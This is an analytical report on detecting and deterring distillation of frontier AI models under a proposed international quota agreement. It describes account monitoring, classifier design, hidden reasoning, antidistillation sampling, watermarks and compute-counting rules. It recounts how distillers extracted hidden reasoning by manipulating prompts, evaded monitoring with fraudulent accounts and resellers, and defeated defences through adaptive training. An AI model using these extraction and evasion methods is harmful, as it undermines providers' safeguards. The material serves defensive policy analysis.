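### Limits by customer, task and price

A limit on each customer is more promising because it can be low for a small clinic and high for a bank, but it is harder to set for large customers. A software company with 1,000 programmers, each running one coding agent, would use 7 billion tokens a day and pass 80 billion in under 12 days. A limit low enough to prevent this would also prevent the company from using the product for the work the product does best.

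Account limits are weaker still if one organisation can open many accounts. The Alibaba-linked accounts, at about 26 exchanges a day each, would have stayed under almost any limit. A useful limit has to apply to the organisation behind the accounts, so the provider needs to know who that is.

The provider could limit only how much text its model writes, since a developer who wants training examples needs long answers. This would affect ordinary coding agents less, because they read far more than they write. But it would mostly not restrict developers who use the model to grade another model's answers, because grading needs only short replies.

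An effective rate limit only slows collection, because stored answers remain usable while the customer gathers more. A customer held to a tenth of the rate of the Alibaba-linked accounts would take 450 days to gather what they gathered in 45. By then the teacher model would be more than a year old, so the delay mainly helps a provider state that wants to keep its lead. Rate limits are a greater obstacle when the teacher grades the student model's answers, because the student's next round of training can't start until the grades arrive.

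Limits by task type conflict with what a recipient state would want from the deal. Anthropic found that the February campaigns concentrated on coding, software tool use and multi-step reasoning. The state would want the same abilities for its own economy, so a deal that rationed them would offer little compensation for a smaller quota. Restricting a narrow field with few legitimate users is easier. For example, a provider could open offensive cyber security work only to organisations it had vetted, with little loss to ordinary customers.

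Higher prices would deter legitimate customers such as hospitals more than developers trying to distill a model. At OpenAI's list prices for output in late 2024, 80 billion tokens cost $800,000 from GPT-4o and $4.8 million from o1. A tenfold surcharge would raise the bill to $8 million to $48 million, which a large AI developer could still afford. The developer can also train repeatedly on answers it has paid for once, while a hospital has to pay for new answers for every patient.

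Ordinary customers can already turn to cheaper Chinese models. On a standardised measure used by a Chinese state research institute, foreign models released in 2026 cost an average of about 118 yuan and Chinese models about 13 yuan, according to 金融界's *国内Token日均消耗量2026年6月约500万亿，为2025年12月近4倍* (2026). A surcharge would widen that gap and drive away the users the deal was meant to serve.

Two narrower pricing changes make more sense. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, the accused companies saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. Charging by the token would remove that discount. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also resumed charging for some blocked requests since 24 September. This makes repeated attempts more expensive without raising the price of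 normal use, although customers also pay when the system blocks their requests by mistake.

### Checking who the customer is

Wildeford and Bearman want AI companies to adopt "know your customer" checks, modelled on those banks use against money laundering. They propose light identity checks for API customers, with particular attention to high-volume buyers. They aim to stop intermediaries from opening thousands of accounts under false names.

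Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it said were the routes most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. A benefit-sharing agreement would probably favour these same groups.

Under a quota deal, identity checks would also tie each request to an organisation that the recipient state could investigate and punish. But a foreign AI company would struggle to tell whether a newly registered firm in Chengdu is a real business or a front. The recipient's own authorities could find out more easily, so the provider would probably have to rely on their word. That works well when a developer is cheating its own government as well as the provider, but the checks offer very little protection if the government is helping the developer.

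The agreement could go further and open the service only to named bodies, such as hospitals, schools, banks and ministries, while excluding companies that train AI models. But many of those companies also have other businesses. Alibaba runs online shops and a cloud business, Xiaomi makes phones, and Meituan, whose researchers trained a model with GPT-4o's help, delivers food. Excluding these companies entirely would deny access to large parts of the economy. If the provider admitted only their non-AI divisions, it would have to trust each company to keep its AI teams from using the service, without being able to inspect the company. Universities are just as hard to classify, since they teach and treat patients but also publish research on distillation.

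A list also has to cover what its members do with the model's answers. Any hospital or retailer on the list could, like the vendors that supplied SenseTime, become a source of transcripts through a sale, a leak or a government order.

Rules against resale address part of this problem. American agencies describe a grey market of intermediaries, or "transfer stations", that resell access to American models. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests. Wildeford and Bearman suggest suing such services wherever courts have jurisdiction over them. Under a quota deal, many of the resellers' ordinary customers could buy access directly, and the recipient state could prosecute unauthorized resellers.

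A complete ban on resale would go too far, however, because most people in the recipient country would probably reach the model through other companies' products, such as a medical records program that sends requests in the background. The agreement would have to permit that kind of resale, but it could require each supplier to register, identify its business customers and keep answers no longer than the service needs. The last condition matters most for distillation but would be the hardest for the provider to check.

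### What providers look for in traffic

Monitoring starts with single requests and then compares them across accounts. In an example from Anthropic, a request tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning. The request is harmless when sent once, but Anthropic becomes suspicious when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same ability. The company looks for large volumes of requests on a few subjects, highly repetitive wording and content especially useful for training.

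Providers pay special attention to requests for reasoning. DeepSeek's accounts, for instance, asked Claude to imagine the thinking behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. The operators of the campaign that OpenAI disrupted in 2026 also sought protected reasoning, which OpenAI's models do not show to customers. According to OpenAI, they got it by manipulating their interactions with the models, not by breaking its encryption or entering a database.

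Comparing accounts reveals coordination that no single request would show. DeepSeek's accounts had identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and synchronised timing. The American agencies advise companies to also look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and subscriptions with unusually high use.

Many of these signs would mean less once the customers were lawful:

| Sign | Why it is suspicious now | Innocent explanation under a quota deal |
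|---|---|---|
| Traffic from the recipient country | The provider does not sell there | The agreement promises access |
| Many accounts with the same payment details | A barred company may be hiding its size | A ministry or large employer pays for its staff |
| Full use from the first day | Somebody may have opened the account for bulk collection | A hospital group has switched on a new system |
| Thousands of similar requests | The answers may form a training set | A company is applying one instruction to all its records |
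| Attempts to obtain hidden reasoning | The working is valuable for training | Few, apart from authorised research |
| Use of false identities | The customer may be evading a ban | Few, since honest customers could register openly |

The last two signs would remain useful. False identities might even become more informative, because people who only wanted to use the model would no longer need them.

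### How well detection works

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, gives early results of the company's newer defences. Anthropic estimates that they cut the amount of data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company's more specific claim that "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers" had fallen by a factor of 10 to 100. Anthropic also closed tens of thousands of accounts, often within two hours of a campaign's start, according to Radar Digital.

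The system includes a pair of classifiers, models trained to sort requests or conversations into categories. Anthropic has explained this design for an earlier system aimed at harmful content. A small classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes anything doubtful to a larger, more accurate one. The first classifier can raise many false alarms because it does not refuse anything itself. Screening both the request and the answer with a single strong classifier had cut successful attacks by more than half but required 50% more compute, a large addition when a country sends hundreds of millions of requests a day.

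The reported fall in extraction is large, and the slowdown at Z.ai and Moonshot later in the autumn fits with it. But the figure covers only the hidden reasoning that Anthropic knows distillers were taking. It does not measure how many ordinary answers a customer can still collect and train on, or include distillers Anthropic failed to notice. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not yet faced a highly sophisticated, persistent attempt to get around all the new protections and does not know how long the improvement will last.

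Anthropic puts the classifiers' false-positive rate below 0.1%. If that is the share of legitimate requests they wrongly flag, a whole country's traffic could still produce many false alarms. Moving 1% of China's June traffic to the provider's models would mean about 350 million exchanges a day, at 5,000 tokens each, and up to 350,000 false alarms a day. If a developer collected 16 million exchanges over 100 days, or 160,000 a day, more than two-thirds of the alarms would be false even if the classifiers caught every one of those exchanges. Against a campaign the size of Alibaba's, about one-fifth would be false.

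Counting alarms per customer improves these odds. A business that sends 1,000 unrelated requests would expect at most one false alarm, while a distiller might set off hundreds. Anthropic reserves tighter limits and bans for accounts with repeated attempts. The calculation no longer holds when an honest business has a routine task that resembles distillation, because the same harmless request sets off the classifier every time.

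The published rate also comes from a comparatively easy problem. Few customers have an innocent reason to extract hidden reasoning, so a classifier can look for attempts to do so. An ordinary programming question doesn't stand out in this way. Providers that extended the same approach to ordinary answers would have to accept more false alarms, more missed cases, or both.

### Grading and task-writing

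An organisation that uses a model to grade work sends much the same traffic as a developer who uses it to train a student model. Schools mark essays against a list of criteria, call centres score thousands of conversations for politeness and accuracy, and software companies have one model judge another's answers before they release a product. They all send large numbers of requests that repeat the same instructions and need only a short reply. The grading requests that Anthropic traced to DeepSeek could have come from any of these organisations.

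A monitor might look for several attempts at the same problem, with scores that improve over weeks as a student model learns. That pattern would justify suspicion, but a company could also produce it by comparing suppliers' models or testing successive versions of its own customer-service software.

Requests to write tasks are no easier to tell apart. An examination board needs thousands of new questions at controlled levels of difficulty, with reliable answers. Programmers ask for test cases, and training departments ask for realistic exercises. A developer preparing tasks for reinforcement learning would ask for much the same material. The requests differ in who receives the material and whether a person or a model then attempts the tasks.

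SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) similarly argues that judging large business customers and organisations that benchmark models by their behaviour can both flag legitimate use and miss distillation. Toner also expects that many measures against distillation would wrongly flag legitimate activity and hinder commercial use. Under a quota deal, wrongly blocking a hospital or a ministry would have diplomatic consequences, because it could put the provider state in breach of its promise.

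Distillation would be hardest to detect when a company uses requests relayed from its own customers, because the traffic would be ordinary use. The provider would see no change when the company decided to train on the replies it had saved.

### Sharing warnings between companies

A developer can divide its requests among several providers so that each sees only modest use. American agencies say the accused companies had software that switched automatically to another route when one provider blocked them. Under per-customer limits, a company with accounts at four providers would have four allowances. Providers need to compare records to close this gap.

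Anthropic already gives technical indicators of distillation to other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. Toner told the Senate in April that companies share some warnings under a 2015 law on cyber security information, but that their lawyers advise them to limit this because it might breach competition law. She asked the Justice Department to clarify what companies may do together, and recommended strengthening the small voluntary programmes through which they exchange information with the government.

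The April White House plan also included information sharing. A Lawfare commentary treated that part as a familiar, weak response. In September the agencies again urged companies to correlate activity across model providers, cloud platforms and resellers. SecureWorld notes that competing AI companies have no established mechanism for this, and that the agencies did not say who would organise it or what legal protection the participants would have.

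A quota deal would be a reason to build such a mechanism, because enforcing the deal would depend on it. Companies now share information about accounts that break their rules, but to enforce a combined limit they would have to pool data on lawful customers, including public bodies in another state. The National Security Agency is among the agencies asking for closer cooperation, and a recipient government would hardly want its ministries' records to end up with an American intelligence service.

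### Who would read a ministry's requests

The requests themselves are even more sensitive. Officials may paste in draft laws, tax files or negotiating positions, and doctors may include patient details. Anthropic used the metadata attached to requests to identify individual DeepSeek researchers, and similar metadata could reveal which official in a foreign ministry was working on which problem. A recipient state might reasonably refuse to let a company under the provider state's laws keep the requests or their metadata.

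The provider's logs are the best available evidence for detecting distillation. The provider can compare customers, recheck old requests when it discovers a new pattern, and adjust its classifiers quickly. The agreement could forbid the provider to use the logs for anything else or give them to its government. But the recipient could not easily verify compliance, and that government might later order the provider to break the agreement.

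A neutral monitor could read the requests instead. Toner describes a similar arrangement for checking AI companies' sensitive safety information, in which an independent auditor would work on the company's premises under a confidentiality agreement, so that the information largely stayed under the company's control. For a quota deal, staff acceptable to both states could examine suspicious traffic in the provider's data centre and report only whether a customer appeared to be breaking the rules.

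Such a monitor would have to automate most of its work. If its staff spent two minutes on each of 350,000 false alarms a day, it would need about 1,500 people working eight-hour shifts. It could restrict human review to customers with many alarms, but then the classifiers would determine which cases anyone saw. The recipient state would also want to know what the classifiers detect, to be sure that they are not used to search for state secrets. The provider state would want to keep that confidential, because a developer who knew the criteria could adapt to them. A monitor trusted by both states could inspect the classifiers on their behalf.

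Privacy-preserving checks would involve as few human readers as possible. The classifiers would examine each exchange automatically, delete the text and keep only statistics for each customer: how many requests it sent, how repetitive they were, and how many were flagged. Some processors can isolate a program from the rest of the computer and certify which program is running. The recipient state could use that certificate to confirm that the provider had installed the agreed software.

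This arrangement protects confidentiality but makes detection harder. Investigators who learned of a new method could not go back to deleted requests, and counts might not be enough to tell whether a school or a developer was using the model for marking. The arrangement also still requires trust, because the model must process a request to answer it, so the text must be on the provider's computers at least briefly. The processors that certify the software would probably also come from the provider state's industry.

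The agreement might combine these approaches, with full monitoring for large commercial customers and automatic counts for hospitals. Ministries might insist on complete exemption, which would leave only a limit on volume. A limit of about 12 million tokens a day would be needed to keep an exempt ministry's yearly use below the 4.3 billion tokens of answers that DeepSeek used for its distilled models, but two coding agents would exceed that limit.

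## Restricting and marking the model's answers

A provider can change the model's answers instead of monitoring its customers, which avoids identity checks and the need to read a ministry's requests. But restricting answers makes the model less useful to everyone, including hospitals and schools as well as developers who distil. Marking is less disruptive because it leaves the answers as useful as before, even for training. It relies on later finding traces of the marked answers in a suspected student model.

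### Withholding token probabilities

The mildest restriction is to return an answer's text without its token probabilities. Early APIs often supplied both, but many providers have since restricted the probabilities because of the risk of extraction (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, 2026). Without the probabilities, a developer can't match the teacher's full distribution or correct a student token by token, as Alibaba did with its own models.

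Honest customers lose little when a provider withholds the model's probabilities, because people who only read the answers never see those probabilities anyway. Some software uses them to estimate the model's confidence, and would have to send the same question several times instead.

Withholding the model's probabilities has little downside and is worth doing, but it leaves most of the distillation risk in place. In mathematics, Hong and colleagues' student models learned more from plain-text grading than from the teacher's probabilities, and DeepSeek's distilled models learned from text alone.

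### Hiding the reasoning

Companies that sell reasoning models typically hide the models' full reasoning from users, according to the *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic return a summary instead, which keeps the richest training material from anyone trying to distill their models.

Agents also reveal some of their reasoning between actions, when they write a few sentences about what they have found and will try next. Anthropic began shortening these passages too with its Fable 5 model. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blog's account of the company's report, a small model rewrites each passage of 50 to 500 tokens as a shorter paraphrase.

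Anthropic tested these defences by fine-tuning base models on real transcripts. It counts a distillation attempt as successful if the developer gets roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and the student model trained on them actually improves at agentic coding, cyber attack or biology. The defences clearly reduced the students' gains in coding and cyber attack, but results in biology were mixed. Anthropic called the defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

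Anthropic's tests stopped at fine-tuning, but a serious developer would probably go on to reinforcement learning. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) included that step in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*. They report that outsiders can partly reconstruct hidden reasoning, and that after reinforcement learning, student models trained on the reconstructions did about as well as those trained on the full traces. The students had only 3 billion weights, the subject was mathematics, and the commercial teachers were not their companies' best models, so the result may not hold for frontier models.

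Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues found in *The Distillation Game* (2026) that student models gained meaningful ability from training on commercial models' reasoning summaries alone. But Constantin reported that tougher safeguards had slowed Moonshot and Z.ai. Hiding reasoning may therefore be a bigger obstacle in practice than in these experiments, although model providers tightened their monitoring at the same time.

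When users receive only a conclusion and a summary of the model's reasoning, honest users can't check the reasoning itself. A tax official, for example, can't see whether the model skipped a step. However, summaries can shorten the wait and may keep a model from disclosing passwords it has memorised.

A provider could go further and leave steps out of the answer itself, but Javaheri and colleagues point out that this would hurt both kinds of customer equally. A mathematician who asks for a proof needs all of it, and so does a developer who wants to train on it. Similarly, a customer who asks for software needs the whole program, and an agent that works on a customer's computer has to send its commands there. Hiding the reasoning also does little against a developer who uses the teacher only to grade a student's attempts, because the developer needs only the score.

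### Antidistillation sampling

A provider can also return a full answer but alter it so that a student learns less from it. The best-known method is antidistillation sampling, introduced by Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*. The provider can't know which student a developer will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in, called the proxy. The method has four steps:

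1. The provider chooses a task it wants to protect, such as mathematics, and measures the proxy's loss on it. It then computes the gradient g of that loss, which is the direction in which a small change to the proxy's weights would make it worse fastest.
2. It saves a second copy of the proxy with the weights moved slightly in that direction, by ε × g.
3. Each time the teacher is about to write a token, both copies of the proxy compute their probabilities for every possible token x. The difference is an estimate of how much a student would suffer from training on x:

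```
Δ(x) = [ log p_worsened(x) − log p_proxy(x) ] / ε
```

4. The teacher draws its next token from an adjusted distribution, where p_T is its own probability and τ is the temperature:

```
P(x) ∝ exp( log p_T(x) / τ + λ · Δ(x) )
```

Step 3 works because of a symmetry. Training a model on a token shifts its weights so that the token becomes more likely. If making the proxy worse also makes "glass" more likely, then training the proxy to write "glass" will make it slightly worse, because both effects equal the same product of two gradients. Without this shortcut, the provider would have to simulate a training step for every token in the vocabulary at every position in the answer.

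A higher λ does more harm to the student but takes the teacher further from what it would have written. In the earlier sentence about pouring coffee, the teacher's scores were 6 for "cup", 3 for "glass" and 0 for "shoe". If Δ is −1 for "cup", +1 for "glass" and 0 for "shoe", and the temperature is 1, the teacher writes "cup" 95% of the time with λ = 0, and 73% with λ = 1. With λ = 2 it writes "cup" only 27% of the time, and "glass" becomes the usual choice.

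Savani and colleagues used a DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights as the teacher, a Qwen model as the proxy and a Llama model as the student. With the defence, the teacher could still get 70% right on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, while its traces left the student worse than before distillation. Raising the temperature, which makes the teacher's choices more random, had the same effect on the student only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%. Libon and colleagues report that a milder setting of the defence lowered the student's accuracy by about 40% and the teacher's by 20%.

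Accuracy understates how much these defences degrade the text for a reader. In one published trace, from a setting where the teacher scored 82%, the working is mostly readable but ends by calling the girl in the problem "Stingy Betty". In another, from a setting where it scored 71%, the model repeats the word "fiber", outputs an apology that it can only provide a certain kind of software request, and then gives the right answer. An accuracy test counts both as successes. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) therefore argues that developers of such defences should also measure whether the traces are fluent and usable.

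### Later ways of altering answers

Allouah and colleagues proposed a cheaper method called Product-of-Experts, which mixes the teacher's probabilities with those of a weak proxy:

```
P(x) ∝ p_T(x)^(1−γ) · p_proxy(x)^γ
```

The formula needs no gradients. It suppresses tokens to which the teacher assigns a much higher probability than the proxy does, on the theory that these tokens carry what a weak model has not yet learned. The traces were also easier to follow than those from antidistillation sampling, according to a Claude model that scored them on whether a reader could check each step. A human who rated 30 traces largely agreed with the model's scores.

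In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026), a second model rewrites each of the teacher's finished traces, without changing how the teacher samples. It is instructed to keep the answer correct but make the reasoning bad training material. With the most effective instructions, the students' accuracy fell by up to 61.3%, to below 20% on both GSM8K and a harder set of competition problems. The teacher's accuracy rose because the rewriter corrected some of its mistakes.

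That improvement depended on using a rewriter with about 120 billion weights to correct a teacher with 7 billion. A company protecting its best model has no stronger model to correct its answers. Rewriting also delays every answer, and Allouah and colleagues found that it can make traces significantly worse for readers.

Other variants are meant to reduce these drawbacks. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) changes only a few influential parts of a trace, so that the changes are harder to notice. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) relies on variations in style and needs neither a proxy model nor a separate rewriting step.

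### Whether altered answers still teach

Most early evaluations assumed a developer who asks each question once and trains on the answers as given. *DistillGuard* (2026) justifies this assumption on the grounds that a defence that fails against such a developer will also fail against a more capable one. But a defence that works against this simple approach may still fail against a developer who adapts.

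Allouah and colleagues tested this by letting the student give more weight to the traces that helped it most. The student sent no additional requests. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Problems and defence | Teacher | Student that trains on everything equally | Student that adapts | Time to generate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, no defence | 87 | 57 | 57 | 1× |
| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82 | 34 | 52 | 2.9× |
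| GSM8K, Product-of-Experts | 82 | 39 | 49 | 1.6× |
| Competition problems, no defence | 62 | 15 | 15 | 1× |
| Competition problems, antidistillation sampling | 61 | 9 | 13 | 3.9× |
| Competition problems, Product-of-Experts | 60 | 9 | 13 | 2.3× |

Antidistillation sampling seemed to lower the student's GSM8K score by 23 points. When the student adapted, its score fell by only 5 points, about as much as the teacher's. The sampling would also have made honest customers wait almost three times as long for answers.

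Libon and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by varying how many requests the developer could send and which features the API offered. Under some of these assumptions, the student's 40% loss shrank to a few percent. They also argue that with any defence that lowers the teacher's accuracy, honest customers who get wrong answers will ask again, so the provider has to allow for extra requests, which a distiller can also use to replace bad answers.

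Reinforcement learning undoes more of the damage. Javaheri and colleagues trained students with half a billion weights on a teacher's traces, using antidistillation sampling at settings that cut the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% or 86%. Right after distillation, all these students were worse than one trained on unaltered traces. After reinforcement learning, the students from the 10% and 30% settings had almost caught up, and they did better than a student given only reinforcement learning. Only the 86% setting did lasting harm to the student, but it also made the teacher nearly useless. The researchers think even a 10% loss of accuracy would be too much for a commercial product.

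They explain the recovery by saying that distillation increases the number of problems a student can solve at least once in many attempts, and reinforcement learning makes it solve them reliably. A flawed trace can still help the student reach that first correct solution. Ma and colleagues' rewritten traces remained harmful after paraphrasing and after a training method that emphasised the more informative steps, but they have been tested only with fine-tuning, not with reinforcement learning afterwards.

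How much this matters under a quota deal depends on whether the recipient has enough chips for reinforcement learning. Altered answers might hold back a developer with a small hidden cluster, but they would do little to slow a state with several thousand chips, because the state would probably use reinforcement learning anyway.

Altering answers would also strain trust between the states. Libon and colleagues describe how leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, showed that the API silently added fake tool definitions to some sessions to defend against distillation. A foreign ministry that discovered its supplier was secretly making answers worse would find it hard to tell whether the aim was protection or sabotage. The agreement could require the provider to disclose the method and limit the loss of accuracy, but disclosure would also help a distiller adapt.

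### Finished applications instead of an API

The most severe restriction is to offer only finished products, such as a tutoring program or a tool that drafts hospital discharge letters. The product's maker sets the model's background instructions and decides what users can ask and what form the answers take. If the provider's own companies run these products, no domestic company relays the traffic. That would close the route that Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek used to save exchanges from their customers' requests.

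The owner of a student model would mainly lose breadth. It could no longer choose its questions freely, and the choice of questions made a clear difference in the *OpenThoughts* experiments. But a narrow product still exposes the skill it was built for, and imitating a single skill worked even in the 2023 experiments by Gudibande and colleagues.

General-purpose applications expose much more, because users can ask them almost anything. None of the antidistillation experiments above used a finished application, so they don't measure how much a student could still learn through one.

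Application-only access would hurt honest users more than any of the other restrictions. The recipient's software companies couldn't build their own products on the model, and a hospital with an unusual records system would have to wait for a foreign company to support it. A country with a small software industry might accept this, but for China it would be poor compensation for a smaller quota. A coding assistant would be among the most valuable applications on offer, but its output is also the kind that distillers want.

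### Watermarks that pass to the student

A provider that can't stop others from training models on its model's answers can still mark those answers. In a common type of statistical watermark, a secret key and the last few tokens determine which part of the vocabulary is on a "green list" for the next token. The provider adds a small bonus to the scores of the green tokens before the model chooses one. Readers don't notice the change, but anyone with the key can count how many tokens are green.

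If the green list always covers half the vocabulary, about half the tokens in unmarked text will be green by chance. For a text of n tokens, of which G are green, the test computes

```
z = (G − n/2) / √(n/4)
```

and converts z into a p-value, the probability of finding at least that many green tokens if there is no watermark. With 575 green tokens out of 1,000, z is 4.7 and the p-value is about one in a million. A survey, *Building Intelligence Identification System via Large Language Model Watermarking* (2024), describes values below 10^-5 or 10^-6 as a high level of confidence.

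*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) showed that a student model trained on watermarked text can pick up a preference for the same green tokens. The preference is slight, so the test needs more text. If a student chooses green tokens 52% of the time, a sample of 1,000 tokens gives a p-value of about 0.1, which is inconclusive, while a sample of 20,000 gives a p-value below one in 100 million. These figures assume that each token is independent evidence, so testers leave out tokens that the student could have copied from the text in front of it.

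According to *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025), the strength of the trace that marked text leaves in a student model depends on the watermark, the share of marked text in the training data, the student's size and the fine-tuning method. In the 2024 experiments, a test that used the student's weights detected the trace with p-values below 10^-5 even when only 5% of the training text was marked.

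The test is stronger when testers have the student's weights, because they can feed the student the teacher's marked text and record which token the student would choose at each position. Without the weights, testers have to prompt the student to write and look in its output for contexts that often occurred in the teacher's answers.

Watermarks do little harm to honest users. In the *TextSeal* (2026) experiments, student models trained on watermarked traces scored 81.0% on GSM8K, against 78.8% for those trained on unmarked traces, so the watermark did not make the text worse to learn from. But watermarks are weaker where the model has little choice of wording, as in much of programming and arithmetic, and distillers particularly want these skills.

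### Marks designed to survive training

Newer methods are meant to strengthen the inherited trace. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) adapts antidistillation sampling for this purpose. The teacher favours tokens that would train a proxy student to produce more green tokens, whereas the original method favours tokens that would make the student worse at a task.

Ma and colleagues plant a secret association instead. Their rewriting model inserts a statement that links a chosen trigger to a chosen target into 10% of the traces. Testers later prompt the suspected student and see whether it has learned the link, which requires access to the model but not to its weights. The table compares this with two older kinds of mark on GSM8K, using 5 and then 20 test questions:

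| Mark | Student | Detected after 5 / 20 questions | False alarms after 5 / 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted association | Llama, 8 billion weights | 100% / 100% | 0% / 2% |
| Planted association | Llama, 3 billion | 55% / 99% | 0% / 0% |
| Planted association | Qwen, 1.5 billion | 98% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| Green list, all traces marked | Llama, 8 billion | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Green list, all traces marked | Qwen, 1.5 billion | 39% / 88% | 0% / 0% |
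| Replaced synonyms, all traces marked | Llama, 8 billion | 94% / 100% | 76% / 100% |

Synonym replacement is useless as evidence because the test also flags models that never saw the marked text. The planted association does far better, but each rate comes from only 100 trials. Even with no false alarms in 100 trials, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3%. That may be good enough for a company deciding whether to investigate a customer, but a government making a public accusation would want far more trials, or a test with p-values like those above.

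A mark also has to survive what a developer does to the student after distillation. Ma and colleagues could still detect their association after three attempts to remove it, all of which also lowered the student's accuracy, but they did not try reinforcement learning. *Watermark Basins* (2026) reports a test that does not need the student's weights and still detected distillation after reinforcement learning, after the student was compressed to use less memory, and after some of its weights were deleted. The experiments covered six families of student, four teachers and four watermarks. Further training on clean text hid the signal in the student's writing, but a test that examined the weights still found it.

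### What a match would prove

If a provider state tested a recipient state's model and found a match with a p-value below 10^-6, that would be strong evidence that the model had been trained on text marked with the provider's key. The accusations made since 2025 rest mainly on records of requests, which cannot show this.

A trace of marked answers in a domestic developer's model would not show how they got there. Under a quota deal, millions of lawful users would put the frontier model's answers into web pages, reports and software, and the developer could absorb them while training on public data. DeepSeek says this happened with AI-written text in R1's base model. The developer might also have started from an open-weight model that someone else had trained on marked answers. A strong trace would be harder to explain in these ways than a faint one, because its strength depends partly on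 the share of marked text in the training data.

A separate key for each customer would help identify the source. If a model matched only one retailer's key, public data would be an unlikely explanation. But checking more keys makes a false match more likely. With 10,000 customers and a threshold of 10^-5, a model not trained on the marked answers would match at least one key about 10% of the time, so the threshold would have to be much stricter. Separate keys would also let the provider trace any leaked document to the ministry that requested it.

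The recipient state could reasonably suspect that its accuser had tried many keys and reported only the one that matched. To prevent this, the provider could deposit its keys with a neutral body before using them. That body could run the test itself and check the rate of false alarms by including models that had certainly never seen the marked text.

Even an undisputed watermark match would not show how much ability the student model had gained from the marked text or how much computing power the distillation had replaced. Finding no match would prove even less, because a student can learn from a teacher without training on its text. When the teacher only grades the student's attempts, for example, the student trains on its own writing, so a watermark in the teacher's text has no direct way to pass to the student.

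The provider also needs access to the suspected model. It can test open-weight models from companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot without anyone's permission. A government that had broken its quota would probably keep the resulting model secret, so the provider would need a treaty right to test it, preferably with access to the weights.

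## Counting distilled training against the quota and inspecting for it

A treaty right to test a suspected model is of little use unless the agreement specifies what the model's developer may not do. If the quota is measured in FLOP, that depends on how the agreement counts distillation. The teacher model runs in the provider's data centres, so a rule that counts only computation on the recipient's chips omits the teacher's computation.

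### Four rules for one training run

The 32-billion-parameter student from the earlier example took 3.7 × 10^21 FLOP to train on 800,000 teacher answers. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a developer needs approval only for training runs above 10^22 FLOP. The draft counts only the compute used to train the student, not the compute the teacher used to produce the answers, because it defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters, and answering requests does not change the teacher's parameters.

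A second rule would add the computing the teacher did to write the answers. At two operations per active weight for each token, a teacher with an assumed 200 billion active weights would have used

```
2 × (200 × 10^9) × (6.4 × 10^9) ≈ 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP
```

The student trained on the answers three times, but the teacher generated them only once, so the teacher's token count is 6.4 billion, not 19.2 billion.

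A third rule would also count part of the teacher's training compute toward the student's total, because that training makes the teacher's answers worth copying. If the teacher took 10^26 FLOP to train and the rule counts a ten-thousandth of that, it adds 10^22 FLOP, which alone equals the monitoring threshold. The fourth rule bans training on the answers altogether.

| Rule | FLOP counted | Against the 10^22 line | What an inspector has to know |
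|---|---|---|---|
| Student's training only | 3.7 × 10^21 | Under | The student's size and amount of data, or the chips' running time |
| Plus the teacher's inference | 6.3 × 10^21 | Under | Also the teacher's size and how much it wrote for training |
| Plus a ten-thousandth of the teacher's training | 1.6 × 10^22 | Over | Also the compute that went into the teacher |
| No training on the answers | Irrelevant | Banned at any size | Where the training data came from |

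The first rule is the easiest to check and adds no requirements for honest developers. Its weakness is that it counts a billion tokens of a frontier model's reasoning the same as a billion tokens of any other data.

Under the second rule, the compute added to the count depends on the relative size of the two models. The ratio of the teacher's inference to the student's training is the teacher's active weights divided by three times the student's weights and by the number of passes. This ratio is 0.7 in the example, but 22 for a student with one billion weights, which is small enough to run on a clinic's own computer. The smaller student's total would still be only 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP, so the rule would rarely stop its developer, but most of the count would come from a model whose size the developer doesn't know. The agreement would have to include a fixed, public rate for each teacher, such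 as 4 × 10^11 FLOP per token, and a provider may not want to reveal even that rate.

The provider's bills show how many tokens a customer bought, but not which of them became training data. Counting all of them would make no sense, because the software company with 1,000 coding agents, at 7 billion tokens a day, would pass 10^22 FLOP in four days without training anything. The second rule therefore depends on the developer's own account of which tokens it trained on.

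The effect of the third rule depends on what fraction of the teacher's training compute is charged to the student. In the example, a charge of about one 27,000th, added to the 6.3 × 10^21 FLOP already counted, would bring the student to the monitoring line, and a charge of one 1,000th would take it past the draft's 10^23 limit on post-training. There is no technical reason to choose any particular fraction between these two. A flat charge is also unfair to small users. A clinic that fine-tuned the same student on 1,000 answers would use about 5 × 10^18 FLOP and be charged about 2,000 times that.

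A charge in proportion to use would be fairer but would soon shrink to almost nothing as the teacher's total output grew. A teacher writing a trillion tokens a day would produce 64 trillion in about two months, and the example's 6.4 billion tokens would be a ten-thousandth of that. After a year the charge for the same answers would be only 1.8 × 10^21, and the student would be back under the threshold. Also, only the provider would know how much compute the teacher took, and overstating it would use up the recipient's quota faster.

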